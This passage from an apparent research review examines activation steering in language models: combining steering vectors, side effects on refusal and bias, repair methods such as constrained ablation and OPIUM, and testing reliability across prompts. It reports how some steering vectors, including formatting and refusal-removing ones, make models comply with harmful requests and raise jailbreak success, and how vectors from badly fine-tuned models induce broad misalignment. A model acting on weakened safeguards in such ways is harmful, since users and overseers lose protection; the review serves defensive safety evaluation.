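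It is also unclear how much of ORBIT's lead comes from the shared rotation. ORBIT steers every layer, while the plain sum acts at only one. ORBIT also applies a calibrated boost, which is a form of addition. For pairs of traits in Qwen, the average score was about 1.7 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost, so most of the gain came from the boost.

ORBIT did better than simpler ways of combining rotations in both pairs tested. For empathy and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, rotating for empathy and then sycophancy left empathy at its unsteered score of 6.75 and moved sycophancy only from 1.94 to 1.88. The reverse order raised empathy to 7.31 but still barely changed sycophancy. ORBIT raised empathy to 8.75 and sycophancy to 3.44. For the conflicting pair, concise and expert, ORBIT's average score was 7.03, only slightly above the 6.91 from averaging the separate rotations.

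ORBIT can also raise one attribute while lowering another. In Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the casual score from 1.50 to 8.19 and cut the expert score from 7.31 to 1.41, but coherence fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Casual and expert writing are close to opposites, so these two scores are easy to move in opposite directions.

With all five tones steered at once in Llama-3.1-8B, ORBIT scored 4.90 and the plain sum scored 4.58. The unsteered model had scored 5.16 when the judge rated three tones, so there is no sign that steering all five raised the average.

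The learned methods did poorly in these tests. MAT-STEER raised the average for pairs of traits in Llama-3.1-8B from 1.42 to 1.51, while ORBIT reached 3.08. A separate test on Llama-3-8B tried to make answers more helpful, more coherent and shorter. MAT-STEER had the opposite effect on all three, while ORBIT left helpfulness about the same and slightly improved the other two. Ghasemi and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so a team that knew MAT-STEER or K-Steering better might get better results with it.

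### Do behaviours share a few dimensions?

A small set of vectors might control most behaviours if a few dimensions in activation space accounted for them. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, looked for such a structure in the Big Five personality traits. They extracted one vector per trait and applied principal component analysis to the five vectors. Three components accounted for 93% to 96% of the variance in four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters.

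Five vectors can vary around their average in at most four dimensions, so three components would account for 75% of the variance even if the vectors all had the same length and were at right angles to one another. The reported 93% to 96% therefore shows some overlap between the traits, but far less than the percentage alone suggests. A test with 50 traits would be much more informative. For the larger set of roles behind the Assistant Axis, for instance, it took between 4 and 19 components to account for 70% of the variance.

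A small shared subspace would also rule out fully separate controls, because if five traits really lay in three dimensions, no choice of strengths could set all five independently. Bhandari and colleagues did not test this in their main experiments, where they steered one trait at a time. Feng and colleagues describe vectors for the same five traits as approximately orthogonal. The two teams used different examples and mostly different models, so the number of dimensions may depend on how researchers extract the vectors.

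### Perpendicular vectors that change the same behaviour

Even nearly perpendicular vectors can fail to give separate controls. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion for each token. The target traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and translated the probe back into a steering vector.

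The largest cosine between any two of the vectors was 0.086. By the geometry alone, these should be five almost independent controls.

Yap then ran the model as an agent in 50 scenarios, where it could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user for help. The table shows how far each vector, at a strength of 2, moved three measures of behaviour, in standard deviations from the unsteered model.

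| Vector added | Not asking the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Every vector, even the deference vector, made the model less likely to ask the user. The persistence vector also shortened the runs. Yap concludes that all five mainly change one disposition, whether to act alone or defer to the user.

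Perpendicular steering vectors can affect the same behavior because later layers may combine them. Suppose a model asks for help whenever the sum of two activation coordinates falls below some threshold. Adding 1 to either coordinate has the same effect on whether the model asks, even though the two changes are perpendicular.

The autonomy and tool-use rows show what this means for control. Suppose a developer wants to raise other tool calls by 1 standard deviation and leave asking unchanged. If a is the amount of the autonomy push and b the amount of the tool-use push, and the effects are proportional and add up, then

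0.94a + 0.68b = 0

1.00a + 0.62b = 1

The solution is a = 7.0 and b = −9.7. Since each push in the table has a strength of 2, the developer would need strengths of about 14 and −19. At a strength of 5, the autonomy vector already stopped the model from making any tool calls. The cosine of 0.074 between the two vectors did not reveal this problem, since a geometric correction would have lengthened the push by only 0.3%.

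The evidence for a single axis has weaknesses. A run counts as "not asking the user" even if the model does nothing. Yap found that the persistence and risk-taking vectors only suppressed activity without replacing it, so their scores of 1.29 may largely reflect a model that has stopped working. Most of the vectors also act at different layers, which makes the angles between them less meaningful, although the one pair from the same layer had a cosine of just −0.065. The study tested only one model and did not compare these vectors with random ones.

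The vectors also differed in their effects. At their best settings, the autonomy vector led the model to run code in 48% of its tool calls and search the web in 44%, while the tool-use vector led it to search the web in 88%. Steering may therefore be able to control which action the model takes, as well as whether it acts.

In Itai and colleagues' tests, a model invented an actress. This is a milder case of the same problem, because their directions for harm and for unknown entities also had a low cosine similarity.

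### Rebuilding joint directions from single ones

All of these methods start from vectors for single behaviours. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead extracted a direction for a combination of traits and then asked whether the single-trait directions could account for it. They used eight "functions" from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as exploring possibilities and checking logical consistency, but the method would work with any set of scored traits.

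They had a language model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters and scored each character on all eight functions. To get a single direction, they took the ten characters with the highest scores for one function and the ten with the lowest, had the model answer questions as each of them, and computed the difference in means. For a joint direction, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores instead. They then looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that bring

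w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

as close as possible to the joint direction, where u₁ and u₂ are the two single directions. Suppose these are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the joint direction is (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). The best weights are 0.6 and 0.6, and they leave a residual of 0.53 in the third coordinate, which no mixture of the two can supply. That is 28% of the joint direction's squared length.

Across 12 combinations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the matching pair of single directions fit better than unrelated pairs but left substantial residuals, so a sum captures only part of what distinguishes characters who are high on both functions.

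The missing part could be real, since someone both inventive and logical may have a manner that is more than a bit of each. It could also be noise, because each direction rests on only 20 characters and the joint ranking selects different characters from the single ones. Two estimates of the same single direction, from different characters, would probably leave a residual too. Zai and colleagues also leave open whether the rebuilt direction steers the model less well than the original. A developer would need to know this before extracting a separate vector for every combination.

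### Which sense of "low-dimensional" has support

"Low-dimensional control" can mean that a developer has few numbers to set. This is true of every method here, mostly because the method's design fixes how many there are. A sum of three vectors has three strengths because the developer chose three vectors. Finding good values is harder, because each vector can affect every behaviour, which makes nine effects for three vectors and three behaviours, and 25 for five of each. The developer can estimate these effects with one sweep per vector if every behaviour is scored in every sweep. The combined setting still needs its own test, since effects that follow an S-shaped curve will not simply add up.

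It can also mean that behaviours occupy few dimensions of activation space, but the evidence for this is mixed. Safety refusals need close to one dimension, while general refusals seem to need more than five. The Big Five result is compatible with moderate overlap between traits. The residuals in joint directions suggest that combinations may involve dimensions missing from the single vectors.

The third meaning is that a model has few behaviours that can vary independently. Yap's results suggest this for agents. ORBIT's weak results with three tones are also consistent with it, though conflicting requests explain them just as well. If so, some of a developer's controls will adjust the same behaviour under different names, and improving the geometry of the directions will not separate them.

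None of these studies combined controls for refusal, hallucination and tone in one model. A developer who wants all three should measure how each of the three vectors affects each of the three behaviours before choosing a method. If each vector mainly changes its own behaviour, simply adding each one at its own best layer is probably good enough. If two vectors change all three behaviours in the same proportions, it makes more sense to drop one of them.

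## Measuring side effects on safety and capability

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward answering in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The share of answers in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%. But steering also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, which the JSON score doesn't measure. Of 400 undisguised harmful requests, the model complied with none before steering and 46 (11.5%) afterwards.

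Entanglement means that steering one behaviour also changes others. Some of these changes are harmless, but a developer can't tell whether a vector causes harmful ones without testing behaviours that seem unrelated to the one being steered.

### The order of checks

It makes sense to order the checks so that each result helps interpret the next, and to compare the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts in each check.

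1. Target behaviour, at the strength the developer plans to use.
2. Coherence. This comes early because broken output can look like better safety.
3. Capability, on tasks such as mathematics and general knowledge.
4. Several safety benchmarks, including plain harmful requests, disguised ones, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, factual questions and tests of bias.
5. Social behaviour, such as sycophancy.

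The first three tests require the fewest resources, and a vector that fails them doesn't need the rest. The largest side effects tend to show up in the last two, though many developers will be tempted to stop after the first three.

### How SteeringSafety measures entanglement

SteeringSafety, the benchmark Siu and colleagues used to study hallucination, covers nine "perspectives" with 18 datasets. The perspectives are refusal, two kinds of hallucination, two kinds of bias, social behaviour, reasoning, epistemic integrity (such as resisting common misconceptions) and normative judgement (moral and political views). The team steered the first five and measured the effects on all the others, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

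They compared five methods. Three use difference in means: directional ablation, a variant that sets the component along the direction to a typical value instead of zero, and contrastive activation addition. The other two add directions based on principal components, one at a single layer and the other at several.

Effectiveness is again the share of the remaining gap that steering closes, averaged over the datasets for the steered behaviour. Side effects have a formula of their own:

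entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

This average covers all the other datasets. If four other scores change by 0, +1, −1 and −10 points, entanglement is √(102/4), or about 5 points.

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also counts an improvement in an untargeted behaviour as entanglement. Averaging can also obscure a single bad result. If one score out of 16 falls by 20 points and the rest don't change, entanglement is only 5.

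Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to compare methods. For removing refusal, the two ablation methods had ratios of 4.6 to 9.7, far higher than those of the other methods. But a method that barely has any effect can still have a high ratio if its entanglement is low. The method that adds principal-component directions at several layers scored above 7 for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen, yet none of the successful bias interventions closed even 20% of the remaining gap. A developer should therefore set a minimum for effectiveness before comparing ratios.

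### What moved and what didn't

Steering barely affected reasoning, with entanglement below 2% whichever behaviour the team targeted. It affected social behaviour and normative judgement most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. The largest single drop in a social behaviour was 76%.

Some of this gap may come from the tests. The main reasoning tests are multiple-choice, and a small disturbance rarely changes the chosen answer, whereas a judge model scores social behaviour from free text. Even so, a developer who checks only a standard exam will probably conclude, wrongly, that steering is harmless.

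Removing refusal made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations unnecessarily. It also severely damaged Llama's results on morality and explicit bias, but barely harmed Qwen's.

Steering against hallucination also shifted the political views that models expressed. The benchmark asks models whether they agree with a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion and counts how often they choose the left-leaning one. Across models and methods, the shifts ranged from 25 points right to 28 points left. When steered against contradicting the prompt, Gemma moved left and Llama moved right. These shifts would be hard to guess from the vector's purpose, and a developer who tested only one of the two models would have been wrong about the direction of the shift in the other.

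Improving one half of a goal can worsen the other. The benchmark measures implicit bias with questions that invite stereotypes. In Qwen, reducing this bias sometimes increased the model's agreement with openly toxic statements.

Side effects are also common outside safety. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards each of about 50 behaviours and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. They steered at five strengths that kept the text coherent, had a judge model score every answer from 1 to 4, and fitted a line to the change in each score with strength. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector.

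Significant effects were typically small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the model doesn't explain the effects. In a single pattern that accounted for about 64% of the variation, vectors that made the model explain more and take more initiative also made it less concise, and vice versa. A developer who adjusts tone should expect these traits to shift together, whatever the vector is called.

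*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven measures of side effects in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The ranking of methods changed from one measure to the next, so a method can score well overall but do badly on the measure a developer cares about.

### Filters and gates

Siu and colleagues used a KL filter to reject steering settings that change the model's outputs on ordinary prompts too much. When they dropped the filter and chose the most effective setting, effectiveness on refusal and hallucination rose, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter takes little compute and is worth using.

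Conditional steering, which acts only on prompts that pass a test, did better still. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to that of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added little entanglement. It did badly on bias because the bias questions resemble the ordinary instructions that the team used to calibrate the test, so steering switched on when it shouldn't have. Steering Llama away from contradicting the prompt also had side effects even when it was conditional, making the model less moral, much more openly biased and partly willing to answer harmful requests.

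SteeringSafety only tests weakening refusal, which is a large gap for someone who wants to adjust it. Siu and colleagues left out strengthening refusal because adding a refusal vector makes models refuse everything, and because their unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. The first reason applies to adding the vector to every prompt, but AlphaSteer and similar methods strengthen refusal more selectively. SteeringSafety doesn't test whether these methods change sycophancy or political views.

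### Harmless goals can weaken refusal

Xiong and colleagues also steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, which worked but made the models much less safe. In Llama 3 8B, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 2% to 0%, a difference of two prompts out of 100. Compliance with undisguised harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%, or from 8 to 154 out of 400.

That result isn't very surprising, since the compliance vector is the refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more worrying because the vector came from formatting instructions and had no obvious link to safety. Its effect was also larger against an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. The attack succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama 2, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The attackers could send prompts but had no access to the steering.

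Xiong and colleagues suggest that the first few words of a response matter most. A safety-trained model usually begins a refusal with a stock phrase and, once it has, tends to continue refusing. A vector that favours an opening bracket or "Sure" makes the model less likely to start a refusal. In support of this, they found that steering changed next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens, especially for harmful prompts. A KL filter that averages over harmless prompts could easily miss this change.

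They also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that steering moved about 60% of harmful prompts to the side occupied by harmless ones. This is weaker evidence because the plotting method distorts distances.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for a geometric explanation. If r is the refusal direction, with length 1, then adding αv moves an activation along r by

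α(v · r)

If a steering vector of length 5 has a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction, adding it at a strength of 1 moves the activation by −1 along that direction. This weakens refusal somewhat, in addition to the vector's intended effect.

Steering with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness changed how often attacks succeeded on six models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points or lowered them by up to 50. Under an attack that dictates how the answer must begin, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in its effect on attack success in the five larger models, but almost none in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen.

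The overlap also affects harmless prompts. A vector that opposed the refusal direction reduced false refusals, while one aligned with it increased them sharply. A vector that appears to improve safety may therefore just be making the model refuse more often, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

Removing the overlapping part of the vector shrank the average change in attack success, counting both increases and decreases, by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. If overlap were the main cause of the damage, removing it should have prevented most of that change. Overlap is therefore a good predictor of the damage in these tests, but at most a partial cause.

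Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation, in three models, between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. The disagreement with Li, Fastowski and colleagues may come from the measurements, since they counted successful attacks while Ong and colleagues averaged a judge's refusal scores over six kinds of prompt, most of them harmless. A strongly negative cosine is still a good reason to worry about a vector, but vectors with a cosine near zero also need safety tests.

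### Constrained ablation

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, give up on the known refusal direction and learn which direction to remove. The repaired vector is

v* = v − (v · r)r

where r is now a learned direction of length 1. Training chooses r to meet an objective under two constraints.

Training aims to restore refusal on harmful prompts, both plain and disguised. It compares the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models assign to words that typically begin a refusal, such as "cannot", and penalises any drop in the steered model. An increase counts as an improvement, so the repaired model can end up safer than the unsteered one.

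The first constraint preserves the vector's intended effect. On prompts that bring out the target behaviour, the repaired vector must give next-token probabilities close to those the original gives. The second constraint prevents over-refusal by requiring that refusal words be no more likely on harmless prompts than they are without steering. Training automatically increases a constraint's weight when it is violated and lowers it again once it is met.

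The team tested steering vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The table gives the mean attack success rate over all behaviours and attacks, followed by the worst case, both at a steering strength of 1.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Constrained ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
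| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% / 43.5% | 35.0% / 63.5% | 33.6% / 61.4% | 15.7% / 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% / 20.6% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 7.5% / 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% / 4.7% | 12.5% / 51.2% | 10.8% / 51.4% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction from the steering vector undid only 1.4 of the 10.5 points that steering had added in Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.7 of 11 in Llama. One likely reason is that refusal can depend on more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so a given vector may disturb a direction other than the standard one. Later layers may also recreate the removed component from what is left of the vector.

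Constrained ablation brought the mean below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and to within a point of that level in Llama. It was trained on three of the attacks and also worked against three others. The effect on the target behaviour was 105% of the original in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. False refusals on XSTest were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

Both constraints are necessary. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points. Dropping both constraints raised false refusals by 50 points and improved attack success by only about 2 points over the full method.

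Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. Their results show that a safer vector with much the same effect exists, which is what a developer needs, but they give weaker support to the claim about separate parts. Removing one learned direction can change a vector substantially. For example, removing (0, 1) from (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), which points 45 degrees away from the original. In general, removing a suitably chosen direction can turn a vector by any angle less than 90 degrees, towards any side. The training procedure could therefore be finding a safe vector among a huge range of alternatives, without isolating a distinct "unsafe component". Such alternatives would be expected if, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, many vectors can have the same effect.

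### OPIUM

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, optimise the whole vector directly, keeping its length fixed. They choose it to minimise

|z(v) − z(v₀)|² on useful prompts + λ|z(v) − z(0)|² on harmful prompts

Here z is the activation at a later layer, v₀ is the original steering vector, z(0) is the activation without steering, and λ sets the weight on safety. With the repaired vector, the model should behave as it does with v₀ on useful prompts and as it does without steering on harmful ones. The procedure takes minutes and needs only 32 prompts of each kind.

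In Qwen2.5-7B, steering for corrigibility raised compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM reduced this compliance to below the unsteered level while keeping the gain in corrigibility. Directly removing the refusal direction did not fully restore safety in Qwen, and in Llama-3.1-8B it weakened the intended effect.

OPIUM can also repair a refusal vector that causes over-refusal by swapping the roles of the two sets of prompts. The table first shows full answers to harmless requests that sound sensitive, then compliance with harmful requests.

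| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% / 32.5% | 43.7% / 25.3% |
| Refusal vector | 38.4% / 14.1% | 39.0% / 15.3% |
| OPIUM | 61.3% / 27.5% | 41.0% / 20.3% |

In Qwen, the repaired vector removed the over-refusal but kept only 5 of the 18 points of added safety. In Llama, it kept half of the added safety and recovered less than half of the lost answers. The 5 points in Qwen are uncertain because the unsteered model complied with 28.7% of harmful requests in the first experiment and 32.5% in the second, although both used 320 prompts from the same part of the same benchmark.

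Constrained ablation and OPIUM both look for a nearby vector that keeps the intended effect without the damage. Constrained ablation compares the words the model is likely to produce and lets a developer set how much change is acceptable. OPIUM compares activations, so the developer has to choose λ and the comparison layer, and Aravindan and colleagues have no principled way to choose the layer. Constrained ablation has been tested on more models and attacks, but neither paper tests the other's method.

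Both repairs must be rerun for each new vector, and both can fail if the side effect is part of the goal. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of a vector that changes the answer's language. A safe refusal should be in the new language, but matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts pulls refusals back towards English. *STR* (2026) proposes another way to find directions with fewer side effects, by fitting them on a frozen replacement for part of the model.

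### Broad harm from a narrow vector

A steering vector from a narrow task can also cause harm well outside that task. Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one kind, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering can have the same effect.

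Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and averaged the differences in activations to get a vector for each layer. Adding these vectors to the original model produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, although none of the categories tests code security. Overall, the original model with the vectors added gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model did. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice had similar effects.

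The rate of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose with steering strength at first, then fell as the output became incoherent. A low rate at high strength is therefore not evidence that the model is safe.

This differs from the JSON result because the training data was bad to begin with. A developer who computes vectors by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original could therefore pick up flaws in the fine-tuning data along with the intended behaviour. It is unclear how general the effect is. Cao and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which vectors mostly affected their own subject, and work by Dunefsky and Cohan in which vectors for insecure code also brought out unrelated harm. The results may differ because the vectors were constructed differently.

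*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines a related risk, the effect on refusal when developers add persona vectors during fine-tuning.

### Is superposition the cause?

Siu and colleagues suggest that entanglement may come from superposition, since a model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions can't keep them all separate. Different models would arrange their concepts differently, which would explain why the same intervention moves political views left in one model and right in another.

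Superposition is compatible with almost any pattern of side effects, so to test it, researchers would have to find the overlapping components behind a particular side effect and show that the steering vector acts through them. Siu and colleagues say nobody can yet do this at the scale of a full language model, and they present the idea as a hypothesis.

Ong and colleagues' results suggest that overlap between concept directions at the steered layer can't fully explain side effects. Overlap, measured by cosine similarity, is symmetric, but side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

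Accidental overlaps also don't easily explain why a single pattern accounts for most of that variation, since they would be expected to scatter side effects more widely. The later layers probably turn many different steering directions into similar changes, though nobody has shown how. Links between behaviours, such as longer answers having more room for caveats and explanations, seem to explain only part of the pattern. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, and the same pattern was much weaker in unsteered text.

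### Predicting which behaviours to test

Testing every vector against every behaviour requires many steered answers. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 per model to measure their 67 behaviours, so they looked for a way to predict side effects from at most about 2,000 unsteered answers.

1. For each behaviour, train a linear probe p that reads its score from the activations at a later layer.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the activation at the steering layer.
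3. For a steering vector v, calculate (Wv) · p. A positive result predicts that steering will increase the behaviour, and a negative one predicts a decrease.

Unlike cosine similarity, this method can give different answers for A's effect on B and B's effect on A. For the 10% of side effects predicted to be strongest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time.

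The method is worse at predicting the size of side effects. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, and ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other vectors identified the largest side effects more accurately than the method did. A developer with several vectors for the same model could therefore list its most sensitive behaviours, test those first, and use the method's predictions to choose others to test.

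Neither approach is enough to show that a vector is safe to release. Xiong and colleagues recommend running safety tests, including automated attacks, on the steered model itself, and repeating them whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

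## Testing whether a control holds across prompts, conversations and model versions

Suppose a developer scores a model's answers to 100 prompts with and without a steering vector. The score rises by 1 point on 70 prompts, stays the same on 10 and falls by 1 point on 20. The mean effect is (70 − 20)/100, or +0.5. A vector that raised every score by half a point would have the same mean effect but be a much better control, because the first vector does the opposite of what the developer wants on one prompt in five.

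Reporting the standard deviation reveals the difference, since it is 0.81 for the first vector and zero for the second. Increasing the strength won't fix the first vector. If the effects are proportional to strength, doubling it raises the mean effect to +1 but makes the effect on the 20 bad prompts −2.

### A test plan

A developer can look for this kind of failure by changing one feature of the test at a time. The examples below are for a control that reduces sycophancy.

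| What to vary | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | The same false claim put politely, bluntly and with typing errors |
| Topic | Medicine, tax, film |
| System prompt | None, the product's own, one that tells the model to be agreeable |
| Language | English, German, Hindi |
| Conversation length | The claim comes in turn 1, 5, 10 or 20 |
| Model version | The current model and its planned replacement |

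Testing every combination is often impractical. Five wordings, five topics, four system prompts, three languages, three lengths and two versions make 1,800 combinations. Changing one feature at a time from a single baseline takes only 17 tests. This misses failures that occur only when two features change together, so it makes sense to add a few combinations that real users are likely to produce, such as a long conversation in German.

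For each setting, the developer should report the mean, the standard deviation, the share of prompts that moved the wrong way and the share of broken outputs. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 20 of 100 prompts move the wrong way, the true share could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

Responses to some prompts also change between runs without steering. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, ran a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B twice with the same settings, and the model refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) in the first run but complied with them in the second. If 7% of responses change after a developer adds a vector, the change may be noise, so the developer needs at least two unsteered runs for comparison.

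### How often steering moves a prompt the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), the founding study of this problem, tested contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. The sets covered political and religious views, personality traits, and attitudes to matters such as power and being shut down.

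Each question had two options, one of which showed the behaviour. To measure how strongly a model favoured that option, the team subtracted the other option's raw next-token score from its score. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. If the gap between the options goes from −1 to 2 over that range, the steerability is 1. A negative slope means that steering shifts the model's preference on that question the wrong way.

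All 40 behaviours had some questions with negative slopes, meaning that steering pushed the model in the wrong direction, and in several datasets almost half the questions did. A negative slope doesn't always change the answer, since the gap between the options can shrink without reversing, but steering that pushes almost half its inputs the wrong way provides little control.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels. The team had randomised which option was "A" and which was "B", so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Yet one set of questions, about accepting a neutral change of goals, was easier to steer when the target option was labelled B, and a set about self-awareness was easier to steer when it was labelled A. The labels and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained a large part of the variation for some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained for others.

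Users rarely ask a model to answer with "A" or "B", so some of this unreliability may not occur in ordinary use. The more general worry is that even when balancing the examples keeps a feature out of the vector, that feature can still change how well the vector works.

### Carrying a vector to new prompts

Tan and colleagues also extracted vectors under one set of instructions and applied them under another. For example, with questions about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, they added an instruction to believe that humans were watching or that they weren't. Some instructions replaced the system prompt, and others went at the start of the user's message.

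Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original instructions were mostly easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering had a weaker average effect under the new instructions, especially in Qwen.

The team calculated the share of the available effect a vector keeps in a new setting by dividing its slope there by the slope of a vector extracted in that setting. For example, a vector with a slope of 0.6 keeps 75% of the effect if the vector extracted there has a slope of 0.8. Vectors tended to keep more when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings, though the relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and the share kept). This is a drawback because developers mostly want steering where the model does not already behave as they wish.

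The study changed only the instructions, used single-letter answers, and didn't test new languages or long conversations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence from very different tasks. Its honesty direction was extracted from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and the affected user then asked about it. Steering along that direction also raised scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and reduced deception in the game Among Us. It doubled the discovery rate for hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into models, and restored honesty in a model with emergent misalignment. This is an impressive range of tasks for one direction, although honesty may be an unusually easy case.

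### Is the behaviour or the model to blame?

Tan and colleagues found that steerability depended mostly on the dataset. Across the 40 datasets, Llama's and Qwen's steerability scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original instructions and 0.59 under new ones, despite the models' different sizes and training. If a behaviour is hard to steer in one model, trying another is unlikely to help much.

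However, "dataset" covers both the behaviour and the examples that define it. Tan and colleagues list several possible reasons for a failure, including too few examples, poor examples, a behaviour that doesn't correspond to a direction, and a behaviour that the model treats as several separate ones. They ruled out a poor choice of layer by repeating the search for the best layer on the worst datasets, which almost always led to the layer they had already used.

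Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied how the examples were presented. He used 36 datasets from the same family to build vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt. The seven vectors for each behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and datasets that produced poor steering with one type of prompt tended to do so with the others. This suggests that rewriting the prompt template won't make a difficult behaviour easier to steer. Replacing the examples might, since their source made a large difference in Bodin and colleagues' tests of refusal.

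### Geometric warnings of an unreliable vector

Braun found that the two early warning signs discussed under extraction predict how reliable steering will be. Steering tended to be more reliable when the differences within pairs agreed more closely and when the two sets of activations were better separated.

Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and each of the contrast-pair differences averaged to produce it. Suppose two contrast pairs give differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with it. If two other pairs give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is again (1, 0), but each cosine is only 0.32. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but it describes the second two pairs poorly.

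A standard measure of separability along the steering vector is

d′ = (difference between the two averages) / (typical spread within each group)

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2. If the groups are also bell-shaped, a cutoff halfway between the averages puts about 16% of the activations on the wrong side. With a standard deviation of 4, d′ falls to 0.5 and about 40% are on the wrong side. The groups then overlap so much that the same push starts from very different activations on different prompts.

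Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The measurements fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the examples were noisy or mislabelled.

These forecasts are about behaviours, not individual prompts. A developer can use them to drop a weak vector early, but not to identify the 20 prompts in 100 that it will push in the wrong direction. The evidence also comes from only one 7-billion-parameter model choosing between two answers. A low score is a good reason to collect new examples, but the developer still needs to run the whole test plan after a high score.

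### Steering over many turns

The effect of steering can change over a long conversation because the model's earlier answers stay in its context. Each new answer then depends on those steered answers as well as on the steering currently applied.

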